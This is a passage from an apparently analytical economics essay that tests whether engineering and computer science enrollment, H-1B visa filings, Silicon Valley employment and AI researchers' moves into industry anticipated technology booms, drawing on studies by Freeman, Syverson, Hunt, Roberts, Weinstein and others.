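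The swings shrink because each extra unit of wage attracts only 0.8 extra students. If it attracted more than one, each swing would be larger than the last. In *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* (1982), Freeman reviewed the estimates for engineering and concluded that its cycles die down, so only a large shock would make supply overshoot badly. He also found that students react gradually. When pay in a field rises 1%, the number choosing it typically rises by less than 1% in the first year, but by 3 to 4% in the long run if the higher pay persists. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Demographic Trends and the Scientific and Engineering Workforce* (1985) cites a similar range of 2 to 4% for engineering, from work by Freeman and John Hansen on data from 1949 to 1981. A gradual response makes enrollment peak later than in the example.

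First-year engineering enrollment fell 11% in 1958, the year NASA was created. It kept drifting down until 1962 and did not pass its 1957 level until 1965. Yet the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses NASA's creation to illustrate a sudden rise in demand that drives up wages and attracts students. The cobweb model may explain the decline, since the large classes that enrolled in the mid-1950s were graduating in the late 1950s. Anyone watching enrollment for early signs of the space boom would have been misled for years.

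### Syverson's replication

Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis with fresh data. His first attempt, on the 1971 version of the model and the years 1948 to 1967, went badly. It used year-to-year changes, fitted less well than Freeman had reported, and produced few significant coefficients. Syverson suspected the poor quality of the early postwar data. His estimates for 1948 to 1972 agreed almost completely with Freeman's 1976 results, and adding another twelve years changed them little. For forecasting he used the whole period from 1948 to 1986:

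$$\ln E_t = 17.16 - 0.26 \ln G_{t-1} + 0.35 \ln R_t + 0.26 \ln D_t - 1.21 \ln A_t + 0.90 \ln E_{t-1} - 0.43 \ln E_{t-2}$$

The equation is in logarithms, so its weights can be read as percentages. A 1% rise in research spending goes with 0.35% more engineering freshmen in the same year, and a 1% rise in graduates' pay outside engineering goes with 1.21% fewer. Freeman's second equation replaces engineers' salaries with the factors that determine them.

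Syverson judged the model an effective predictor. Its predictions for 1950 to 1986 add up to within 0.6% of the total number of students who enrolled, but this is a lenient test because overestimates in some years cancel underestimates in others. The average error for a single year was about 4,200 students, or 5 to 6%. The model predicted the peaks of 1957 and 1965 in the correct years, but it placed the lows of 1962 and 1973 one or two years too early and the large peak of 1982 two years too late.

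In the data for 1948 to 1972, research spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in engineers' starting salaries, but both rose for much of that period, so a shared trend may explain much of the fit. The model also assumes that students' tastes stay constant. Syverson defended this partly by arguing that engineering students had always been overwhelmingly white and male. Yet the number of women starting engineering degrees rose almost eightfold between 1973 and 1984, according to National Academies figures. Some of the large rise in enrollment probably reflected women's wider choice of careers and had little to do with engineers' pay.

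Even if the model is right, it links enrollment to research budgets and industrial output, which are part of a technology boom. It doesn't measure how fast the technology was improving.

### The forecasts to 2000

Syverson then forecast enrollment for 1987 to 2000, which allows a much harder test. He had to guess future research spending, industrial output and pay, so he worked out seven scenarios. In the baseline, research spending and durable goods output each grew 2% a year and pay in other graduate jobs grew 1% faster than inflation. The actual enrollment numbers come from Science & Engineering Indicators' *Undergraduate enrollment in engineering and engineering technology programs* (2004), whose figures for the 1980s match his.

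| Year | Baseline forecast | Actual first-year students |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 92,712 | 95,453 |
| 1988 | 97,532 | 98,009 |
| 1990 | 109,452 | 94,346 |
| 1992 | 114,164 | 93,427 |
| 1994 | 107,825 | 85,047 |
| 1996 | 100,600 | 85,375 |
| 1998 | 100,284 | 94,909 |
| 2000 | 105,366 | 101,773 |

The forecast was fairly accurate for two years and then went wrong. Syverson expected the small classes of the mid-1980s to cause a shortage of graduates, which would bring students back and produce a new peak in 1992. Instead, enrollment fell to a low in 1994 and recovered in the late 1990s, during the dot-com boom, which no one in 1988 could have included in the forecasting equation.

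A forecast that enrollment would stay at its 1986 level would have been off by an average of about 7,000 students a year, compared with about 12,300 for the baseline model. The model's squared error, the measure Stock and Watson used for economic indicators, was about three times that of the no-change forecast. As with the yield curve, the model's close fit to past data did little to improve its forecasts.

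Wrong assumptions about the inputs may explain part of the error. One scenario assumed that pay in other graduate jobs would outpace inflation by 2.5% a year, and its forecast was within 2,500 students of the actual figure in every year from 1989 to 1994. That match looks like luck, because the early 1990s began with a recession, which makes such rapid pay growth unlikely, and the same forecast was 27,000 students too low by 2000. The other six scenarios were too high in every year from 1989 to 1996.

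### Whether students look ahead

In Freeman's model, each cohort of students assumes that current salaries will still be on offer at graduation and doesn't learn from the experience of earlier cohorts. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the US data reasonably well. They also found enrollment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects in engineering.

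In their model, pay depends on demand and on the whole stock of working engineers, which grows as graduates enter and shrinks as older engineers leave. Students add up the earnings they expect over a career, giving less weight to distant years, and compare the result with other professions. The two economists presented an earlier version at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*. According to that summary, they tried assuming that students look only at current wages, which gives the cobweb, or at past wages, future wages, or a mixture. The economists concluded that students look forward, which implies smaller swings than Freeman's model.

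Sensitivity to career prospects can't show whether students are shortsighted or farsighted, because the shortsighted students in Freeman's model are sensitive to them too. Most years of data can't settle the question either. Pay usually changes slowly, so the current salary is a fair guide to the salary four years ahead, and both kinds of student would make much the same choices. They would choose differently when something already visible is going to change pay later.

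Students who look only at salaries would ignore a large second-year class, because its members have not yet entered the job market. Students who look ahead would expect to compete with that class and would be more likely to choose another field, as they do in Ryoo and Rosen's model. Syverson's version of the cobweb model gives enrollment two years earlier a weight of −0.43, so, other things equal, a large class now in its third year goes with fewer freshmen. That could be foresight, but it could also be a statistical adjustment for the strong carry-over from the previous year.

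The two views also differ on whether large classes are regularly disappointed. In the cobweb model they are, and the size of the class predicts the disappointment. If students use all the information they have, they will still make mistakes, but class size should not predict the direction of those mistakes. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that students' past responses to announced "shortages" had led to surpluses a few years later, which favors Freeman's view. Syverson cites research favoring the other view by Mark Berger, who found that students choose majors more by predicted career earnings than by starting pay.

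The order of events in the 1970s gives some support to Ryoo and Rosen. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that new engineers' pay premium over the average new professional was lowest in 1975, at 7.5%, and highest in 1981, at 21.1%. First-year enrollment had already risen 45% between 1973 and 1975, which is hard to explain if students were following that premium. Enrollment then peaked in 1982, a year after the premium. However, Syverson compared engineers with male graduates aged 25 to 34 and found that their relative pay stopped falling in about 1973, so whether enrollment recovered before pay depends on the comparison group.

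Students probably look ahead to some extent, but not far enough to avoid every glut. The workshop's participants noted that turning points are harder to predict than trends and appear in the data only years after they happen. Students deciding at eighteen whether to study engineering therefore have to predict a turning point before the data show it.

### What foresight would mean for the signal

If students anticipate future wages, enrollment can change before pay does. In the worked example, suppose students learn of the coming boom a full cohort in advance. They can work out that 68 graduates would earn 70 each, so 68 enroll while the wage is still 60. A forecaster who saw the larger class would have several years' notice of the rise in wages. If the boom takes everyone by surprise, even farsighted students can react only once it has begun, so enrollment no longer rises before wages do.

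What a surge in enrollment indicates also depends on students' foresight. Farsighted students raise enrollment from 60 to 68 and keep it there. Shortsighted students first raise it to 74.4, an increase nearly twice as large as the lasting rise in demand justifies. When students are shortsighted, a very large class therefore points to falling wages more than to continued growth. Likewise, a drop in enrollment, such as the current one in computer science, could mean that graduates' prospects have already worsened, or only that students expect them to.

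Students' expectations come mostly from news, salary reports and government announcements, all of which a forecaster can read directly and sooner. Ryoo and Rosen argue that subsidizing technical training ahead of demand is a mistake unless the government knows more about the future market than the people in it. Conversely, a forecaster who relies on enrollment is hoping that students know something she doesn't, and the engineering record offers little evidence that they do. Enrollment predicts the supply of graduates more reliably, since most of those who will graduate in four years are already in class. But the share who finish varies, so Syverson's assumption of a constant 61% was a simplification.

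### Temporary visas

The cobweb cycle depends on employers having to wait for new graduates. That became less true in 1990, when the United States increased the number of temporary visas for skilled workers, such as the H-1B. The National Academy of Engineering argues that employers can now change the number of engineers within about a year, the time it takes to apply in the annual visa round. This should make the cycles shorter and the changes in wages smaller.

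Suppose employers in the example respond to the boom by immediately hiring eight engineers from abroad. This brings the number of engineers to 68 instead of 60, and the wage rises to 70 instead of 78. At that wage, exactly the right number of students enroll, 68. If the foreign engineers leave when that class graduates, the market settles without overshooting. If they stay, the wage falls to 62 when the class graduates, and a smaller cycle begins.

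In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that if firms in 2004 could have hired no more foreigners than in 1994, computer scientists' wages would have been 2.8 to 3.8% higher and 7.0 to 13.6% more Americans would have worked in the field. Because foreign recruitment seems to have held down wages and drawn fewer Americans into computing, a forecaster who looked only at domestic enrollment would have underestimated the growth in demand.

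Engineers come from neighboring fields as well as through visas. Of the people working as mathematicians in 1972, 8% had become engineers by 1978. But the timing of the visa expansion allows a comparison of the enrollment cycle before and after it. First-year engineering enrollment fell 26% between 1982 and 1994. In 2006, after the dot-com crash, it was only about 5% below its 2002 level, and the National Science Board's *Undergraduate enrollment in engineering and engineering technology programs* (2018) shows it rising every year from then until 2015, by 46% in all. The smaller decline is consistent with the National Academy of Engineering's argument, which implies smaller swings, but nine years of unbroken growth don't look like a faster cycle. Steadily growing demand could have produced the same record if employers hired each larger class as it graduated.

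## The dot-com boom: students, visas and Silicon Valley jobs, 1995 to 2005

The dot-com boom, the rush of investment into internet companies in the late 1990s, has an unusually precise end date. Most engineering booms have no agreed end date, which makes it hard to say whether students moved before or after them. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy with technology companies, stood at 740 at the start of 1995, reached 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and had fallen to 1,108 by October 2002. The figures come from Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, part of a history of computer science teaching by the computer scientist Eric Roberts.

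The Nasdaq reflects what investors would pay for technology companies, so measuring a signal's lead or lag against it shows only when the signal appeared during the technology boom.

### When each signal turned

Most of the student numbers come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association (CRA) counts students each year at departments that award PhDs in computing. The number of new computer science majors peaked at 15,958 in fall 2000, according to Vegso (2008), *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07*. CRA put the low at 7,798, in fall 2006. A separate UCLA survey asks freshmen at all kinds of colleges what they expect to study. The share planning to major in computer science fell from 3.8% in 1999 to 1.4% in 2004, according to CRA's *CS Bachelor’s Degree Production Grows in 2004; Poised for Decline* (2005).

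The Department of Homeland Security's *Characteristics of Specialty Occupation Workers (H-1B)* (2003) counts employers' petitions for H-1B visas. *Crash and reboot* (Mann and Luo, 2010) takes its data on jobs and pay from government payroll records for 11 high-tech industries in Silicon Valley.

| Signal | Peak | Timing against the Nasdaq peak | Later fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshmen planning to major in computer science | Fall 1999 | About 6 months before | 63% by fall 2004 |
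| Silicon Valley high-tech pay, after inflation | 2000 | Same year | 16% by 2004 |
| New computer science majors | Fall 2000 | About 6 months after | 51% by fall 2006 |
| H-1B petitions filed | October to December 2000 | 7 to 9 months after | 60% by early 2002 |
| Silicon Valley high-tech jobs | Late 2000 or early 2001 | 9 to 12 months after | 26% by 2004 |
| H-1B petitions approved | Year to September 2001 | 7 to 18 months after | 40% in one year |
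| Total computer science enrollment | 2001–02 | About 18 months after | 49% by 2006–07 |
| Bachelor's degrees in computer science | 2003–04 | About 4 years after | 43% by 2006–07 |

Only the survey of freshmen turned down before the market did, and it barely moved. CRA's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005) reports that interest fell by over 60% between 2000 and 2004, which implies that at least 3.5% of freshmen still planned to study computer science in fall 2000. Interest had therefore slipped by at most 0.3 percentage points since 1999, which nobody could have told from ordinary variation at the time.

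The number of new majors in computer science and computer engineering was still at a record six months after share prices began to fall. It then fell slowly at first, from 23,416 to 23,090 in fall 2001, according to SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows technology policy. That same fall, the number of students starting PhDs rose 31%, probably because graduate school looks better when jobs are scarce. A forecaster who followed only PhD entrants would have thought the boom was still going.

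Enrollment data don't show clearly whether students at the best departments, who might have known more than others, reacted first. Total enrollment at the 36 top-ranked departments was falling after 1999–2000, two years before it peaked elsewhere. But the number of new majors there began its steady decline only in 2002, two years later than at the rest.

Average pay in Silicon Valley tracked the Nasdaq partly because Mann and Luo's wage figures include stock options. Average pay would therefore have dropped with share prices even if no employer had cut a salary. In constant dollars, it fell from $120,064 in 2000 to $101,057 in 2004, while high-tech pay in the rest of the country fell 1.2%.

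Local employment was a late sign that the boom had ended. Silicon Valley added about 172,000 high-tech jobs between 1995 and 2000, and in December 2000, when the Nasdaq had already fallen by half, unemployment in Santa Clara County was still 2.4%. A year later it was 7.0%. High-tech employers in the region cut about 140,400 jobs by 2004, and roughly 60% of those losses came in 2002, after the national recession had ended.

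Employment was also a poor indicator of the recovery. Profits at the 150 largest companies in Silicon Valley rose 170% between 2003 and 2004, but companies had learned to manage with fewer people or were expanding in cheaper places. In 2008 the region still had 19.9% fewer high-tech jobs than in 2000. Bay Area employment could also lag behind profits during the AI boom, when companies again have new ways to automate their own work.

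### How the visa cap distorted the visa data

Congress caused two misleading turning points in the H-1B figures. The law limits how many people can receive a first H-1B visa each year, with exceptions for universities and some others. For the fiscal year that began in October 1999, the cap was 115,000, and by March 22, 2000, the government had enough petitions to fill it. Employers filed 90,762 petitions in the first three months of 2000 and 55,692 in the next three.

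That drop came just after the Nasdaq peak, but it probably happened because employers had less reason to file once the visas available under the cap were gone, rather than as an instant reaction to the crash. In October 2000 Congress raised the cap to 195,000, and filings jumped to 128,758 in the last quarter of the year, even as technology shares fell sharply. An analyst who didn't know the law would have seen a slump in demand followed by a strong recovery.

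H-1B approval numbers became more informative once the cap no longer limited them. According to the Immigration and Naturalization Service's *FY 2001 H-1B Processing* (2001), only 163,200 approvals counted against the new cap in its first year. The count fell to about 79,100 in the second year. Approvals for first jobs in computing fell 77% between those two years, while approvals in education and medicine rose.

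When a cap limits the number of visas, how quickly it fills measures demand better than the number issued. Employers filled the cap of 115,000 in under six months, but didn't fill the cap of 195,000 in twelve months.

### Why degrees come last

New majors peaked in fall 2000 and degrees in 2003–04. Roberts (2016) explains in *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science* that students become less likely to switch subjects as they reach their third and fourth years. Most students who get that far finish, whatever has happened to the job market, so degrees reflect choices students made two to three years earlier.

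Total enrollment responds later than the number of new majors but earlier than the number of graduates, because it includes students who entered over several years. Suppose a department takes in 100, 120, 140 and then 130 new majors in successive years, and each stays for three years. In the third year it has 360 students. In the fourth it has 390, even though fewer students joined that year, because the 130 newcomers replace a class of 100. The largest class, of 140, graduates at the end of the fifth year.

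Degree counts lag behind enrollment when it rises as well as when it falls. In 2007–08 the number of new majors per department rose 9.5%, according to CRA, while degrees fell another 10%.

National figures added a further delay because they took years to publish. Poleg, in *Computer Science's Three Booms*, dates the national peak in degrees to 2004, when US colleges awarded more than 57,000. The Taulbee Survey came out within months, but it covered only departments with PhD programs, which award a little under 30% of the degrees. In March 2005 the latest nationwide federal data were for 2000–01, and in March 2008 they were for 2004–05. Someone who waited for complete national data would have confirmed the downturn about eight years after the Nasdaq peak.

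### Two busts with different causes

The number of computer science degrees had fallen sharply once before. It nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1986, to more than 42,000, then fell to about 25,000 a year in the 1990s. Roberts argues that the two declines had different causes, though they look similar on a chart.

By his account, students in the 1980s still wanted to study computer science, but universities could not hire enough people to teach them, with about seven open teaching posts for every applicant. Around 1984, most departments began limiting course sizes and restricting entry to the major, and the number of degrees fell a few years later. In the 2000s, departments had places, but students chose other subjects because the industry had collapsed.

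Jennifer Hunt, a labor economist at Rutgers University, gives a more conventional account of the 1980s in *Does the Recent Increase in Computer Science Degrees Reflect Increased Demand?* (2018). Hunt treats both busts as cobweb cycles, in which high pay attracts too many students. The pay of young graduates in computing jobs rose from 1980 to 1985 and then fell sharply for three years. If universities had simply rationed places while employers wanted more graduates, pay should have risen.

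That doesn't disprove Roberts's account, because the record classes of 1985 and 1986 were entering the job market just as pay fell. But his account also doesn't explain why women's interest in majoring in computer science peaked in 1982, according to CRA, about two years before most departments began to turn students away. The decline probably came partly from students losing interest and partly from the restrictions.

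Enrollment counts can't separate those causes, because they include only the students whom departments admitted. Surveys of what freshmen want to study and counts of applicants are closer to measures of demand. In the late 1990s departments were short of faculty. They filled only about half of their open tenure-track posts in 1997–98, and in 1999 the University of Washington hired four computer scientists and lost five. Roberts thinks that if the industry had not collapsed first, universities would probably have restricted entry again, which would have made enrollment peak in the middle of a boom.

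### Why students stayed away

Johnson (2018), in *Computer Science Degrees and Technology's Boom-and-Bust Cycle*, interviewed Mehran Sahami, who had compared the number of new computer science majors at Stanford with the Nasdaq index. Both peaked in 2000 and then fell. The Nasdaq hit bottom in 2002, but the number of new majors kept falling until 2006. Sahami attributes the continued decline to news that companies were moving programming jobs abroad.

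Roberts calls this fear a myth. He says the industry was hiring at its old rate by 2004, and he cites a 2006 report by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that found more information technology jobs in the United States than at the height of the boom. Also in 2006, *Money* magazine rated software engineer the best job in America. On this view, students stayed away because they were wrong about the job market, and low enrollment did not reflect the state of the industry.

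The students had a better case than Roberts allows. By Mann and Luo's count, which covers computer and chip manufacturers as well as software, high-tech industries outside Silicon Valley employed 6.2% fewer people in 2008 than in 2000. A count of programmers in all industries is more favorable, since banks and hospitals hire them too. Hunt's figures, which are closer to what a student would care about, show that the share of graduates aged 22 to 26 working in computing fell rapidly for about five years after the boom, and their pay also dropped. The smaller classes that graduated after 2004 must explain some of the fall in the share, but having fewer graduates would not explain lower pay.

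### Separating demand from supply

The number of computer science degrees awarded began to rise again in 2009. Hunt tried to work out whether employers wanted more graduates or more students wanted the degree. Either change would increase hiring, but higher demand from employers would raise pay, while a larger supply of graduates would lower it or leave it unchanged.

Hunt followed jobs and pay by occupation in a large US household survey from 1979 to the mid-2010s. In computing, both rose strongly in the 1990s, as one would expect if demand had jumped. After 2010 the share of young graduates in computing jobs rose again, but their pay did not trend upward once it had recovered from the recession. She concluded that demand and supply had both increased moderately, and that something other than wages had attracted some of the extra students.

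Engineering's share of all bachelor's degrees had also risen since 2008, by exactly as much as that of computer science. A breakthrough in computing alone wouldn't explain both increases. Hunt suggests that employers wanted quantitative skills in general, or that the 2008 recession had pushed students towards subjects with safer jobs. She calls the evidence only suggestive, because data on pay and employment can't fully separate two changes that happen together. The survey also recorded people's occupations but not what they had studied.

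As in engineering, employers can also recruit from abroad. During the 1990s the number of computer scientists and software developers in the United States rose 161%, against 27% for all workers with degrees, and foreigners made up 29.6% of the increase. Bound and colleagues built a model of this market in which firms can hire new graduates, people from other occupations, or foreigners, who cost more to recruit. Students choose a subject at 20 and graduate at 22. The share of a class that graduates in computer science is:

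$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\left(\beta^2 \, E_{t-2}[V^c - V^o] - \alpha\right)/\sigma\right]}$$

The term in *V* is the value of starting a career in computing minus the value of starting one elsewhere, as students expect it two years before they graduate. They discount it by *β* for each year of waiting. *α* is the appeal of other subjects apart from the careers they lead to, and *σ* measures how much students' tastes vary. When *σ* is small, a slight improvement in computing prospects attracts many students.

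The four economists adjusted the model until it reproduced the boom and bust, then ran it again with foreign recruitment held at its 1994 level. In the second run, wages were about 3% higher, as already described, and computer science enrollment in 2004 was 19.9 to 25.5% higher. Total employment of computer scientists was 3.8 to 9.0% lower, because Americans replaced only some of the missing foreigners.

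The effect on enrollment is large for such a small change in wages, and it depends on an assumption about how much employers cut hiring when wages rise. The economists could not estimate this because firms sponsor most of the visas, so the number of foreign arrivals itself depends on demand. Instead, they tried a range of values, from 1.3 to 4% fewer workers for each 1% rise in wages. Americans might lose nothing if foreign computer scientists create enough new work, or if firms would otherwise have moved the work abroad.

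### Students near the crash

National totals also hide differences between places. Weinstein (2017), in *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, tested whether the dot-com crash put off more students at universities near computer companies. In simplified form, the regression is:

$$\text{share}_{u,t} = \gamma_u + \delta_t + \sum_r \beta_r \times \text{exposure}_u \times [t = 2003 + r] + \dots$$

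The left side is the share of degrees that university *u* awards in computer science in year *t*. Exposure is the computer industry's share of jobs in the surrounding metropolitan area in 2000. The terms *γ* and *δ* remove permanent differences between universities and changes that affected all of them. Each *β* measures how much more the computer science share changed at more exposed universities in a given year, relative to the class of 2003, who were freshmen when the crash began.

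Between the classes of 2002 and 2008, computer science's share of degrees fell by an extra 1.1 percentage points at universities where the industry's share of local jobs was ten percentage points higher. The most exposed universities awarded only 1.6% of their degrees in the subject in 2008, so the extra decline was about 41% in relative terms. Students who were already in their second year or beyond when the crash began did not switch majors, which supports Roberts's explanation of why degrees lag.

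The extra decline began to reverse with the class of 2010, several years after computer employment had started growing again. Weinstein suggests that students overestimated how large or long the slump would be. Alternatively, they may have known that a bad first job can harm a career for years, which would have made avoiding the subject reasonable.

Students in California may simply have heard more about the crash than students in Kansas. To test this, Weinstein compared students who had grown up near San Jose or Austin with similar classmates from elsewhere at the same university, far from any computer cluster. Among students who had shown they were willing to move, those from the clusters reacted no differently from their classmates, but among students who seemed less willing, those from San Jose reacted more. The likely reason is that many people consider the jobs available where they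 want to live when they choose a subject.

In the published version of *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, Weinstein (2022) studied four industry shocks and attributed 15 to 45% of the national change in degrees to the extra response at the most exposed universities. Enrollment near an industry cluster is therefore a sensitive measure of the local industry, but it can exaggerate what is happening elsewhere. Sahami says that the rise in majors at Stanford from about 2008 came before the national rise. This fits the pattern, but one rise at one university is weak evidence that enrollment near a cluster leads the national trend.

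### Students who follow superstars

Students may also respond to a handful of famous companies more than to the typical job. Choi, Lou and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Effect of Superstar Firms on College Major Choice*, studied this using the skewness of share returns within an industry, which is high when a few companies do far better than the rest, even if the average return is ordinary. They matched industries to science and engineering degrees awarded since 1966 and related the number of graduates to skewness three to seven years before graduation, when the students were between their third year of high school and their second year of college.

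A one-standard-deviation rise in skewness was associated with 10.1% more graduates in related subjects, after adjusting for the industry's average return, volatility and wages. When these graduates entered the job market, entry-level pay was 1.1% lower and the number of entry-level jobs had not changed measurably. By Hunt's reasoning, supply had grown more than demand, which suggests that the superstars were not a sign of growing demand.

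The damage seems to last. In a survey of graduates who were 44 on average, those who had studied during a superstar period earned 0.88% less than others and were 4% more likely to have left the field.

The economists ran a separate test on the Nasdaq bubble. For each industry, they identified when share prices broke from their earlier trend in the 1990s and measured the size of the jump. A jump one standard deviation larger was associated with 12% more graduates in related subjects, and then with 6.4% fewer after the bubble. They assume that the jumps reflected speculation rather than better prospects, which is hard to prove for an industry selling a new technology.

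Their evidence from television avoids that problem. When more people watched *Law & Order*, a long-running drama about police and prosecutors, more students took the law school entrance test three to seven years later, and the extra lawyers started on lower pay. The size of a television audience is very unlikely to reflect inside information about the demand for lawyers.

Choi, Lou and Mukherjee (2026) again found lower starting pay for students who followed superstar firms in choosing a major, in *Superstar Firms and College Major Choice*, the published version of their paper. These choices need not be mistakes, since some students may accept lower average pay for a small chance of great wealth. Either way, a forecaster can learn little from them beyond what share prices already show.

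### What an observer in 1999 could have known

By 1999 there was good evidence that employers badly wanted people who understood computers and networks. Computer scientists had earned less than other scientists and engineers early in the 1990s, but by 1998 the gap had nearly closed. Pay and employment had both risen, so the boom couldn't have been only a fashion among students.

Some of the demand for programmers was certain to disappear. Companies were paying them to fix old software before the year 2000, when programs that stored years as two digits might fail, and were buying new equipment for the same reason. Total hiring figures included both this work and work on the web. An observer could have separated the two only by looking at what the new employees were doing.

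Fairlie and Chatterji matched monthly household survey records and found that, between January 1996 and February 2000, people in Silicon Valley were less likely to start high-tech businesses than people in the rest of the country. Counting start-ups there would therefore have been a misleading way to detect the boom.

Professors' moves to companies were perhaps the most interesting signal. In spring 1999 Thorsten von Eicken was leaving Cornell to help start a company when he learned that his department had voted to give him tenure, and he left anyway. Sacrifices like his were some evidence that the technology had commercial uses. But computer scientists have no special knowledge of whether investors are overpaying, and the same professors would have left even if investors were.

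New Silicon Valley firms in internet services, telecommunications and data processing created 7,000 jobs in 2000, but fewer than 1,200 of those were left by 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2011). The internet nevertheless kept spreading through the economy. An observer who inferred from the hiring of 1999 that the technology was important would have been right, but would have been wrong to infer that the companies were worth their share prices. In 2003 it was easy to make the opposite error and underestimate the technology, because enrollment, visas and jobs were all falling.

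None of these records could show whether the technology was improving faster than before. Bound and colleagues attribute the boom to new software, such as web browsers and search engines, and to hardware improvements they describe as rapid but steady. Steady hardware progress had made computers cheap enough for millions of people to go online, and demand for programmers jumped when they did.

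## AI researchers' move from universities to companies, 2001 to 2020

In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, all at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs, by a wide margin. They used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In 2013 Google bought their start-up and hired all three. Other companies soon recruited academics too, much as the first biotechnology firms had gathered around star scientists. If the companies or the academics knew something the public didn't, this recruitment could have been an early sign of the deep-learning boom.

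### Following researchers through payroll records

The most complete evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The study used a large database of scientific papers to identify them. It counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they had published in most was artificial intelligence or one of six related fields, such as machine learning, computer vision and data science.

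The economists then looked for the same people in the Census Bureau's employer-employee records, which cover over 95% of private-sector jobs. Because many authors share a name, the economists searched within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper. They kept a match only if that institution had employed the person within two years of publication. They identified the author in 63% of cases. "Industry" here means any main job outside a college or university, so it includes jobs at hospitals and at companies like Google.

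Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. In 2015 dollars, a researcher at the 99th percentile of pay in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the equivalent academic's pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million, compared with 75% growth among scientists in all fields.

Many of the academics went to large, old companies. In 2017, 2.6% of AI academics under 40 left for what the economists call incumbents, employers at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 staff. By 2021 the figure was 3.8%, while the share leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6%. The age cutoff makes the timing of this shift hard to interpret. Google dates from 1998, so it probably became an incumbent only in 2018, and its recruits would then have switched categories even if academics were still going to the same companies.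 Facebook was too young to count at any point. The total share leaving, which doesn't depend on the definition, also rose.

### Which work companies wanted

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched authors at 89 computer science conferences to their online professional profiles to build career histories for about 150,000 people worldwide. Among those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked three years later for one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), and 26% had tenure-track jobs. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

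The six firms were looking for AI researchers in particular. Each AI paper a student published before graduating was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a first job at one of these firms, about 7% above the average. Papers in other parts of computer science were associated with a slightly lower chance of a job at these firms and a higher chance of an academic job.

Companies also seem to have wanted deep learning researchers, though partly because those researchers were famous. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced careers through the affiliations listed on papers. Academics who had published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to move to industry in a given year than others of the same seniority, gender and field. After adjusting for citations, output and co-authors, the difference fell to 19%.

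None of this proves that the papers got people hired. Students who already wanted to work at Google may have chosen AI for that reason. Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether papers led to jobs using the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes every submission, accepted or not, along with the referees' ratings. Whether a paper with middling ratings was accepted depended heavily on the editor. They studied people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and did not yet work for the six firms. ICLR had accepted submissions from 5,826 of them and rejected submissions from 11,963.

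Most of the rejected papers had much lower ratings, so a simple comparison would be unfair. The economists therefore gave each rejected author a weight:

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that ICLR would accept an author, given their ratings, age, education, and record of jobs and publications. A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 4, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of 1/9. With these weights, the two groups had the same average characteristics before the decision. The economists compared how employment changed in each group afterwards.

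Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points in the third year, although only the men among them saw a lasting increase. Women with an accepted paper were more likely to get a tenure-track job instead. The groups weren't perfectly matched, as accepted papers still had an average rating 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so recruiters may have been responding partly to better work rather than to acceptance itself.

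This result counts against the idea that recruitment reveals private knowledge. If acceptance at a public conference changes whom companies hire, recruiters are acting partly on a list that anyone can read, and a forecaster could have read the conference program instead of the hiring data. However, the ICLR comparison begins in 2017, when deep learning was already well known. Companies that hired in 2010 had much less public evidence to go on.

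### The moves against the milestones

For *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 211 who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Only one left in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. In *2019 AI report tracks profound growth*, Klein reports a similar US count from the AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, with none in 2004 and 15 in 2012.

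The table shows these departures, and the exits of younger academics in the Census records, alongside four events. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all large language models have used, in June 2017. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Event | Outflow before | Outflow after | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result, autumn 2012 | Professors leaving: about none in 2004, 15 in 2012 | 40 in 2017 | Already rising, then rose faster |
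| Company laboratories, 2013 and 2014 | Rising | Still rising | Rose at the same time, partly because the labs hired professors to run them |
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | 40 professors leave in 2017 | 40 leave in 2018; yearly exits of under-40s rise from about 5% to 6.6% by 2021 | Professors before, younger researchers after |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Exits of under-40s rise until 2021 | Census series has ended | Rose years before |

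Between 2004 and 2012 the number of professors leaving grew by fewer than two a year on average, and between 2012 and 2017 by about five a year. Top pay in industry also began to rise steeply in the early 2010s. The surge in recruitment therefore followed the technical advance of 2012, probably by no more than a year or two, and roughly coincided with the investment boom. Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run its new AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $600 million. These were investments as well as hires, so they were part of the boom and can't have been early signs of it.

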